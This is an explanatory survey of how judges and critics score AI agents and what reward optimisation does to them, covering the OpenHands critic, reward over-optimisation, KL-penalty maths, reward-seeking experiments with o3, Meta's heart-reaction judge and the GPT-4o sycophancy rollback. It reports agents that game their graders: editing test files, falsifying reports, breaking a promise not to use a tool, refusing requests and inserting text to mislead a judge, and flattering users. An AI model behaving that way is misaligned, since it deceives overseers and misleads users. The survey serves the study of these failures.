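Few developers can pay for five million marks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, instead looked for ratings in what users did with the agent's code. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* describes the resulting judge, which they call a critic.

They first cut 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments. A segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent signals that it has finished. Each segment gets a single score, so the unit the critic scores is much larger than a step in DeepMind's simulated house but smaller than a whole project.

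Programmers usually submit their changes as a pull request, a bundle that the people who maintain a project either merge or turn away. A merge is a kind of thumbs up. It's a blunt one, though, because every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same label, even if someone later overwrote its work. Code survival is more specific:

survival = the segment's lines still present in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified

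If a segment produced 100 lines and 60 are still there at the end, its survival is 0.6. To turn this into a yes-or-no rating, the team tried two thresholds for success, survival of at least 0.5 and full survival. Requiring full survival gave a better critic, with an AUC of 0.69 against 0.54, so a segment at 0.6 counts as a failure.

Only 4% of the segments had a survival label and 6% had a merge label. Many segments produced no code that the software could trace to a pull request, and the team left doubtful cases unlabelled.

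To use the other 96%, they added 24 training targets that can be judged from the record of the segment itself. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, misunderstanding the request or repeating a failed action three times. Nine concern the user's next message, for example whether it asks the agent to undo its work, and two concern technical faults. OpenAI's o3, a language model, labelled every segment without seeing what happened to the code.

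In outline, the critic's loss for one segment is

L = [sum over the features k of CE(fₖ, qₖ)] + m × CE(y, p)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. fₖ is o3's label for feature k, and qₖ is the critic's prediction of that label. y records whether the code survived, and p is the critic's predicted probability that it would. m is 1 if the segment has a survival label and 0 otherwise, so the critic still learns to recognise behaviour from segments without one. The OpenHands description of the released version lists 25 features plus success.

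The team tested critics on real segments held out of training. Each figure is the AUC for predicting the outcome named in its column heading.

| What the critic learned from | Merge | Code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The critics trained only on benchmark tasks were no better than guessing. Their labels recorded whether code passed a set of tests, and passing tests was a poor guide to which code users keep.

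OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes from scores of 0.69 and 0.58 that survival is a stronger training signal than merging. That conclusion seems too strong, because the scores are nearly equal without the extra features, at 0.65 and 0.64, and the critics were predicting different things. Even the best critic ranks a random failed segment above a random successful one 31% of the time.

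METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that makes the failure of the benchmark-only critics less surprising. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for a well-known coding benchmark. Even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some changes had poor style, and others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

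The adjustment matters for anyone who wants to use merges as ratings. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which were which, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't have their usual automated checks, so their everyday decisions are probably more consistent than that. Still, a judge trained on merges learns from labels that another reviewer might well have reversed.

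### What the critic's scores were good for

The critic's AUC was 0.69 at best, but it was still of some use. Wang, Chen and colleagues first used it to choose among eight attempts at the same benchmark task. On tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the critic's choice was right 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random choice. Without the 24 features it was right 63.6% of the time, and the benchmark-only critic was right 45.6% of the time, which is worse than random. Only 148 of the 500 tasks had such mixed results, so the gain over a random choice falls from 15.9 points on those tasks to a little under 5 on the whole benchmark.

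They also tried accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5, to avoid generating all eight. With the better critic, this took 1.35 attempts on average and beat random selection by 17.7 points. That comparison seems to overstate the gain, since the benchmark-only critic also gained 12.9 points by this measure even though its choices among eight were worse than random. But the benchmark-only critic needed 5.12 attempts, so the better critic saved a lot of computing.

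The best argument for the 24 features is that a critic trained with them improved the choice among four attempts for code from two different agents. The gain was 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. A critic trained on survival alone improved the choice by 7.0 points for Sonnet's code but made it 8.1 points worse for Opus's. A few thousand segments with survival labels were probably too few to keep that critic from learning quirks of one model's style.

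The critic's scores were less helpful for choosing training data. Training an agent on segments the critic had rated highly raised its benchmark score from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks. Training it instead on the same number of segments whose code had actually survived raised the score to 50.4%. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not report using the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, where its errors would matter more.

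According to *The Verification Stack* (2026), OpenHands has since used the critic to score an agent's chance of success while the agent is still working. A low score can stop the run or trigger a retry before a person sees the result. The critic is small enough to make this practical, taking about one second per segment in a test where o3 took 17. One could also reward each step by the change in this score, as DeepMind did with U, but the critic learned from finished segments and might be unreliable on unfinished ones.

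### Dense marks against late outcomes

| | DeepMind's interactive agents | OpenHands critic |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the signal | Raters who watch recordings | Users and maintainers who keep or discard code, plus o3 for the 24 features |
| How dense it is | About 14 human marks per five minutes | One survival label per 28 segments, and o3's labels on every segment |
| What gets a score | Each step | Each segment |
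| What it misses | Steps that look wrong but pay off later | Work that produces no code, and harm that doesn't lead anyone to remove code |

DeepMind's raters could move back and forth through a recording, so they could see how each task turned out. But Abramson and colleagues warn that people may still judge each moment by its immediate effect, because that is easier, and that this can produce short-sighted agents. If people often mark an action as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, a rater might well mark down a programmer for deleting a working function to restructure a file.

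Code survival avoids this problem because the label depends on what code is left at the end. But code can disappear because the user changed the plan, and bad code can survive because nobody looked closely. In the real-use data, segments that o3 had flagged for risky actions without permission were 5 points more likely to succeed than the rest. A developer who cares about permission would need a separate signal for it.

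The 24 features are dense, but no person checked o3's labels. The features also predicted real outcomes much less well than benchmark results. On the benchmarks, segments flagged as incomplete work were 21 points less likely to succeed, but in real use they were about as likely to succeed as other segments. The features therefore seem to help the critic mainly by making its learning more stable, and it would be a mistake to treat them as 24 reliable ratings.

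Late outcomes may matter more as agents take on longer jobs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describe training a coding agent on users' reactions. They expect feedback to become "less frequent but also crisper" because users will judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit. Each rating would then be more trustworthy, but it would have to cover more steps.

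### How well do judges of agents agree with people?

Recent tests in this area mostly use prompted judges, not ones trained on human ratings, but they still give an idea of how hard judging agents' work is. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. When the most precise language-model judge called a run successful, it was right about 70% of the time. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89% of the time.

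Newer judges have done better on phone apps, but the tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs with human labels. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences. A simple judge given 48 screenshots did as well as more elaborate ones. Some judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed a task that the agent had completed earlier. Others failed to account for a condition, such as a request for the *nearest* car park.

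Wang, Gu and colleagues then trained copies of one agent with different sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Share of its "success" verdicts that were right | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

A few points of accuracy made a large difference to the agent. The last two judges were equally accurate, but Qwen more often marked failed runs as successes, and the agent trained with it ended up slightly worse. This fits the idea that rewarding a failure does more damage than missing a success. The evidence is weak, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

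These tests measure only whether a whole run succeeded. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing step-by-step credit. It covers 305 long computer tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task and recorded, for every step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table compares the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person who labelled the same steps independently. A score of 100 means perfect agreement with the annotators, and rare answers count as much as common ones.

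| Question about each step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal, but much worse at recognising progress towards one. Ambiguity can't explain most of this gap, because two people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them. Some cases are ambiguous, though, such as a step that adds a feature but also introduces a bug, where either answer is defensible. The judge was also too optimistic. It marked the subgoal as impossible in only 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people, and giving it more time to reason made this worse.

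These results suggest that a developer with a limited budget for human ratings would get more from using them on the steps between subgoals, where DeepMind's raters did most of their work, and on tasks where the right move is to stop and report that the request can't be done. A language model can probably mark the completed subgoals, which already turns one late verdict per task into about nine earlier ones.

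## How do the judge's scores change the agent, and when does training go too far?

Once a judge can score replies or steps, the developer has to decide how hard to push the agent towards high scores. The gentlest method, best-of-n, leaves the agent unchanged. The agent generates n replies to each request, and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. This is easy to set up and to switch off, but each answer takes n times as much computation to generate.

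A developer can do that work once, during training, by fine-tuning the agent on its own best replies. Lambert divides this method, called rejection sampling, into three steps. The agent writes several replies to each of many requests, the judge scores them, and further training makes the agent more likely to write the high-scoring replies.

Reinforcement learning usually changes the agent more, because low scores count as well as high ones and the judge's slight preferences can build up over thousands of updates. To limit this, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the agent's outputs move away from those of its starting version.

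### The penalised objective and its solution

For a given request, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting agent writes reply y, π(y) the probability that the trained agent writes it, and s(y) the judge's score. The KL distance (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is

KL = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the trained agent's replies

It is zero if training has changed nothing. The aim of training is to maximise

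average score − λ × KL

where λ is the penalty weight. This has an exact solution, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by the exponential of its score over the penalty weight:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y) / λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives s(y) = λ log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives λ log Z minus λ times the KL distance between π and π*. The first term is fixed and the distance is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

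Suppose the starting agent is equally likely to write either of two replies, and the judge scores them 1.0 and 0.2. The odds in favour of the first become exp(0.8 / λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Odds after training | Chance of the higher-scoring reply | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.60 |

Even with the lighter penalty, the agent keeps a small chance of writing the other reply. Always writing the better one would earn 0.861 after the penalty, and the solution earns 0.865. (Real training only approximates the solution, because it works from a sample of replies.)

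### Training on ratings without a separate judge

The rearranged formula also gives an implied score for any reply, based on how far training has moved that reply's probability. In the example with λ = 0.2, training moved the odds from even to 55 to 1, which implies a score difference of 0.2 × log 55 = 0.8, as it should.

DPO, which trains the agent directly on people's choices between replies, relies on this. When two replies answer the same request, the term λ log Z is the same for both and cancels. DPO puts the implied scores straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

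L = −log σ(λ × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the chance of the chosen reply and halves the chance of the rejected one, the loss with λ = 0.2 drops to 0.56. The weight λ still controls how far the agent moves. A related method, KTO, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need pairs.

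### Why a high score selects for the judge's errors

A judge's score is partly real quality and partly error. Suppose the two are independent, and each varies across replies with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 replies will then score about 3.5 above average, with half of that coming from quality and half from error. This happens without anyone intending it, because replies whose errors raise their scores are more likely to come top.

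*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for errors like these. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. More selection therefore still improves the replies, but by less than the scores suggest.

The problem is worse when the judge's error depends on the kind of reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 has a feature that the judge greatly overrates. Users would see such a reply 0.4% of the time with best-of-4 and 63% of the time with best-of-1,000. A test on ordinary replies would rarely include the feature, so the judge's held-out accuracy could still be excellent. Reinforcement learning can then make the feature common in the agent's replies. For example, a chatbot trained to earn heart reactions from users learned to say "bye".

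The overrated feature may be a good one in moderation. Gao and colleagues use the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the judge's training data, the judge may learn that longer is always better. The agent then keeps adding words well after they stop helping, and its answers become longer than any in that data.

### The curve of over-optimisation

Measuring when real quality starts to fall takes many ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large judge that had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was itself trained on human preferences. The large judge labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised replies for a small judge's score and used the large judge to measure real quality.

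For best-of-n, the KL distance depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With d as the square root of the KL distance, real quality followed the curve

real quality = d(a − bd)

measured from the starting agent's average. The number a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the judge's errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = a / 2b and is back where it started at d = a / b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25:

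| d | Real quality | Replies per request (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | about 6 |
| 2 | 1.00 | about 150 |
| 3 | 0.75 | about 22,000 |
| 4 | 0 | about 24 million |

Meanwhile, the small judge's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the agent was steadily improving. The values of a and b are only for illustration, but they suggest that a developer who uses best-of-n with four or 16 replies per request is unlikely to get near the peak.

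Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with n up to 1,000 and tested it with n up to 60,000, where it predicted real quality well. Larger judges had a smaller b. More ratings also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d). It needed a much greater KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the replies and to make them worse. A KL distance that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

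The experiment treated the large judge's verdicts as the truth, so the curve shows only the small judge's failures to match them. The curve leaves out people's own mistakes, such as approving of a robot hand that only seems to grasp an object. The team acknowledged this large gap.

### What later work confirms and corrects

Later studies have repeatedly found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate judge, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Removing the judge therefore doesn't prevent the problem, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too.

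In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained three agents with judges of four sizes that gave a score without reasoning first. Most agents eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but by the end all of them had got worse according to a much larger judge. When the training judge was bigger, the much larger judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

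Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. In an idealised model they prove that, for M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL distance, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. On the most generous reading, 1,000 comparisons justify a KL distance of about 7, and a million about 14. A thousand times more data would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

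They tested the dependence on M using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people. The formula fitted closely and held up when a third of the labels were flipped at random in a realistic way. But they only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed agent, without training it. The comparisons also came from that agent, so the rule doesn't show what fresh ratings of a changing agent would be worth.

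Developers who pick the judge that is most accurate on a fixed test may not get the best agent. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained agents to write stories, using judges that compared two stories and named the better one. Some judges reasoned in writing first, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the judges that answered at once produced the better agent in seven of eight matched settings, as measured by a larger judge trained on Reddit votes.

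The same thing happened within one judge's training. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better agent than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on old stories evidently doesn't capture how a judge copes with the new ones an agent invents to please it. (The two kinds of judge also differed in how the team trained them, so reasoning may not be the cause.)

Gao and colleagues had found that a larger agent peaked at about the same KL distance as a smaller one. In the story experiment with the reasoning judges, larger agents peaked earlier in training. The largest peaked around step 130, a medium one around step 320, and the two smallest around step 460, near the end of the run. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger agents may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they didn't test that.

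The most worrying results are about the large judges that stand in for people. In one of Raychev and colleagues' most successful runs, 94% of the agent's stories began with the same line, which few readers would call good writing. Liu and colleagues found a worse problem in agents trained with reasoning judges. These agents also earned high scores from the large judge, but when the team read the replies, they found that the best of these agents had learned to refuse requests and add text that misled the judge into approving. Warnings in the large judge's instructions didn't help.

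The agent also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this agent's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far stronger model, about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak to manipulate a judge, and had warned that their curve might break down once models could. The curve did break down, at least in this case, because the stand-in's score kept rising while the replies became useless. A rising score from a second, bigger judge is therefore weak evidence of quality unless people also read some of the output.

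### When the KL penalty helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL distance, agents trained with the penalty were no better than agents trained without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, and later results have been more favourable to the penalty in some cases.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training with the penalty, with no restraint, and with the paper's own method. The first row shows how often another model preferred the agent's reply to a reference reply. The other two rows show the share of school maths problems the agent solved.

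| Task and source of the score | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, trained judge | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, prompted judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, fixed rules (a smaller agent) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

In the second row, the agent could solve 37.5% of the problems before training, but it lost nearly all of that ability when trained without the KL penalty. A similar run with a smaller agent showed how this happens. The agent filled its answers with stray brackets and formatting tags that disrupted the judge's scoring. The KL penalty prevented the worst of the damage. In the third row there was no judge, and the penalty only slowed the agent's learning. Developers have likewise dropped the penalty when training several recent models on tasks that code can check.

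Gradient regularisation instead restrains the agent by penalising steepness, meaning places where a small change to the agent would change its score a lot. The idea is that a judge's errors often form narrow spikes, such as a high score for one odd arrangement of brackets, while real quality changes more gradually. Gradient regularisation did best in all three rows, but Ackermann and colleagues note that it could steer an agent towards an error that is broad and flat. Overrating all long answers might be one such error.

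A heavier KL penalty is not always safer, even with a learned judge. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0.1 down to 0.002, the lightest penalty produced the best agent by a wide margin over a run of 260 steps. Under the heaviest, the agent had hardly changed and had missed most of the available improvement. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty did not prevent the eventual decline.

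These mixed results make sense given the solution to the objective, which contains only the starting probability and the score. Suppose an agent checks its facts in 10% of replies and opens with flattery in 10%. Raising either share to 90% adds about 1.76 to the KL distance if nothing else changes, which lowers the objective by 0.35 points at λ = 0.2. The penalty is the same for both habits, so which one the agent picks up depends on the judge's score.

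A low starting probability doesn't offer much protection either. Suppose the starting agent would write a certain reply once in a million times, and the judge mistakenly scores it 3 points above all the others. With λ = 0.2, training multiplies the reply's odds by exp(15), or about 3.3 million, and the agent ends up writing it 77% of the time. With λ = 1, the factor is only about 20, so the reply stays very rare, but so would an equally rare reply that deserved its extra 3 points.

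A single penalty weight thus sets how much to trust the judge on everything. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty score without repairing it. Lowering scores only where the judge is unsure, or stopping to collect new ratings, addresses the fault more directly.

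### Agents that reason about their grader

In most of these experiments, agents probably found the judge's errors by trial and error. A more capable agent can also form beliefs about what is scoring it and act on them, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 noted the conflict in its written reasoning and gave an even number.

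Such clear cases are unusual. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking agent and a well-meaning one act alike. The team therefore changed what the agent believed about the grader:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a fictional world. In that world the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
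2. The team trained one copy of the agent on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies did the same tasks, and the team compared how often each took the option that the grader supposedly prefers.

The opposing preference matters because an agent told only about the grader might assume users want the same thing. The team used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because a capable agent might recognise such instructions as a test.

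In one task, the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its coding job only by using that tool. The team tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
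|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Over the run, the gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78. A second task, in which the agent could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on four versions of o3. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence again grew during training. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so the later versions hadn't simply become easier to sway.

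Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

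The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get the documents to work, so finding no effect in another model wouldn't prove much. The documents described an automatic code grader, not a judge trained on human ratings, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a chatbot. But the pressure is the same in both cases, because an agent that works out what the judge rewards can score higher under almost any judge.

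Reward-seeking could also be hard to train away. If the judge starts to penalise a bad behaviour after people rate it, the agent may learn only that the judge now checks for it. This is a hypothesis from Højmark and colleagues. If it's right, the agent would behave well on the cases it expects a judge to score but could still misbehave on the rest.

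## What do user reactions teach a judge that users did not intend?

A judge can predict people's reactions correctly and still steer training toward the wrong behavior, because a reaction is an unreliable sign of what the person wanted. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a message to a former partner, likes the draft and clicks thumbs up. They send the message and regret it the next day, but only the click goes into the judge's training data.

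What people click, what they would endorse on reflection and what is good for them can all differ. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this among users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They ran an automatic classifier over more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It flagged conversations in which the chatbot might lead someone to a false belief, make a moral judgement for them or take over a personal decision, for example by scripting their messages word for word. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs up more often than they did the average conversation.

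Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's scripts or adopted its moral verdicts, and these users often expressed regret. Approval was above average when users had taken up a false belief. People can regret a message once they see how the other person takes it, but someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it's false. Asking users again a week later would probably catch some of the regretted messages but few of the false beliefs.

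These comparisons are fairly rough. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful chatbot. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary use, the most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

### Meta's judge of heart reactions

The judge that Han and colleagues trained on the rare hearts from users of Meta's chatbot predicted clicks very well. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts went along with users coming back. If a new user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up the figure was 5%. (This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more.)

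The judge learned from a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On 5,000 later conversations, it had an AUC of 0.85. Han and colleagues then gave it the harder task of predicting how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. The judge scored replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions, none of them trained to earn hearts. The correlation between each version's average score and the change in heart rate among live users was 0.95, which is impressive, though ten versions is a small sample. The team concluded that a developer could use the judge to block a release that would lower the heart rate, as long as other tests covered accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

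They next used the heart judge in training. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, all with one judge for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on ratings from hired annotators. The versions differed only in the weight given to the heart judge. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
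|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart judge | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%.

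The judge's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both figures fall within the intervals for the real gains in hearts, so the judge still predicted hearts reasonably well after the chatbot had trained against it. Hearts did go up, so by that standard there was no over-optimisation.

The replies changed in ways people may not have intended when they gave hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though its replies stayed about the same length. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the areas where they had also been most common in the training data.

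### Why "bye" earned a reward

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye, so the two appear together even though the goodbye doesn't cause the heart.

A judge that only has to predict hearts can safely use the link between goodbyes and hearts. The link becomes a problem when the judge is used to train a chatbot, because the chatbot can say goodbye at any time. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user greets the chatbot, and a high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish and the aggressive version of the chatbot says goodbye at every turn. Collecting more hearts would not have corrected the judge, because the new conversations would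 have contained the same pattern.

Goodbyes explain very little of the 28% gain, though. Even if every extra goodbye had earned hearts at twice the normal rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would have added only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the gain must have come from the warmer tone and other changes that are harder to count. "Bye" is a useful warning sign because anyone can search for it, but removing every needless goodbye would leave most of what the chatbot learned from the judge.

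The judge was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Users give hearts to factual answers they think are right, but they usually asked because they didn't know the answer, so they can also give hearts to confident mistakes.

The judge also learned to give refusals lower scores, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot was right to refuse. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to filter such examples out of the training data, but it helped only slightly. They left the data mostly unchanged and relied on the safety judge to offset the bias. The rise in safety violations suggests that it didn't fully do so.

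### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before Meta's study came out, OpenAI had a similar problem in public, which it described most fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

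OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the chatbot used memory of earlier conversations and included fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that in combination the changes "may have played a part" in the shift towards sycophancy. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

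OpenAI didn't claim that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone made ChatGPT flatter users, though people often tell the story that way. It also didn't report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so its account can't establish the cause by itself. The account is consistent with Meta's controlled test, which varied only the weight on users' reactions.

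Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations gave no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and launched it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

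The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes a stronger warning than OpenAI does. It says the update won the live tests because users came back more often, and that managers approved it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on tests and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something that the measurements did not show, but the accounts differ on how clearly those people said so.

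If users did come back more often, that matters for the choice of signal. OpenAI wrote in a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That seems sensible, but the obvious way to measure satisfaction over time is to count return visits, and a chatbot that flatters people may well bring them back. Meta had picked hearts partly because they correlated with return visits.

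OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, invite volunteers to try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. It planned to let users choose between several personalities.

Some users had wanted the agreeable version. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, devoted users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. They had had many months to think about it, so their preference wasn't just a careless reaction. It could still have been bad for them, and thumbs-up ratings can't show whether it was, however many there are.

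### Does the taste for agreement come from ratings?

For ratings to make an agent more sycophantic, the judge has to score agreement above correction when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. They start from the previous section's solution for training with a KL penalty of weight λ. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with the user's mistake scores g points more than every reply that corrects it. Then

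new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(g / λ)

Suppose the starting agent agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and λ = 0.2. The share of agreeing replies rises to 75% if g = 0.5 and falls to 2% if g = −0.5. An agent that starts at 1% rises to 11% when g = 0.5, so knowing the facts offers some protection.

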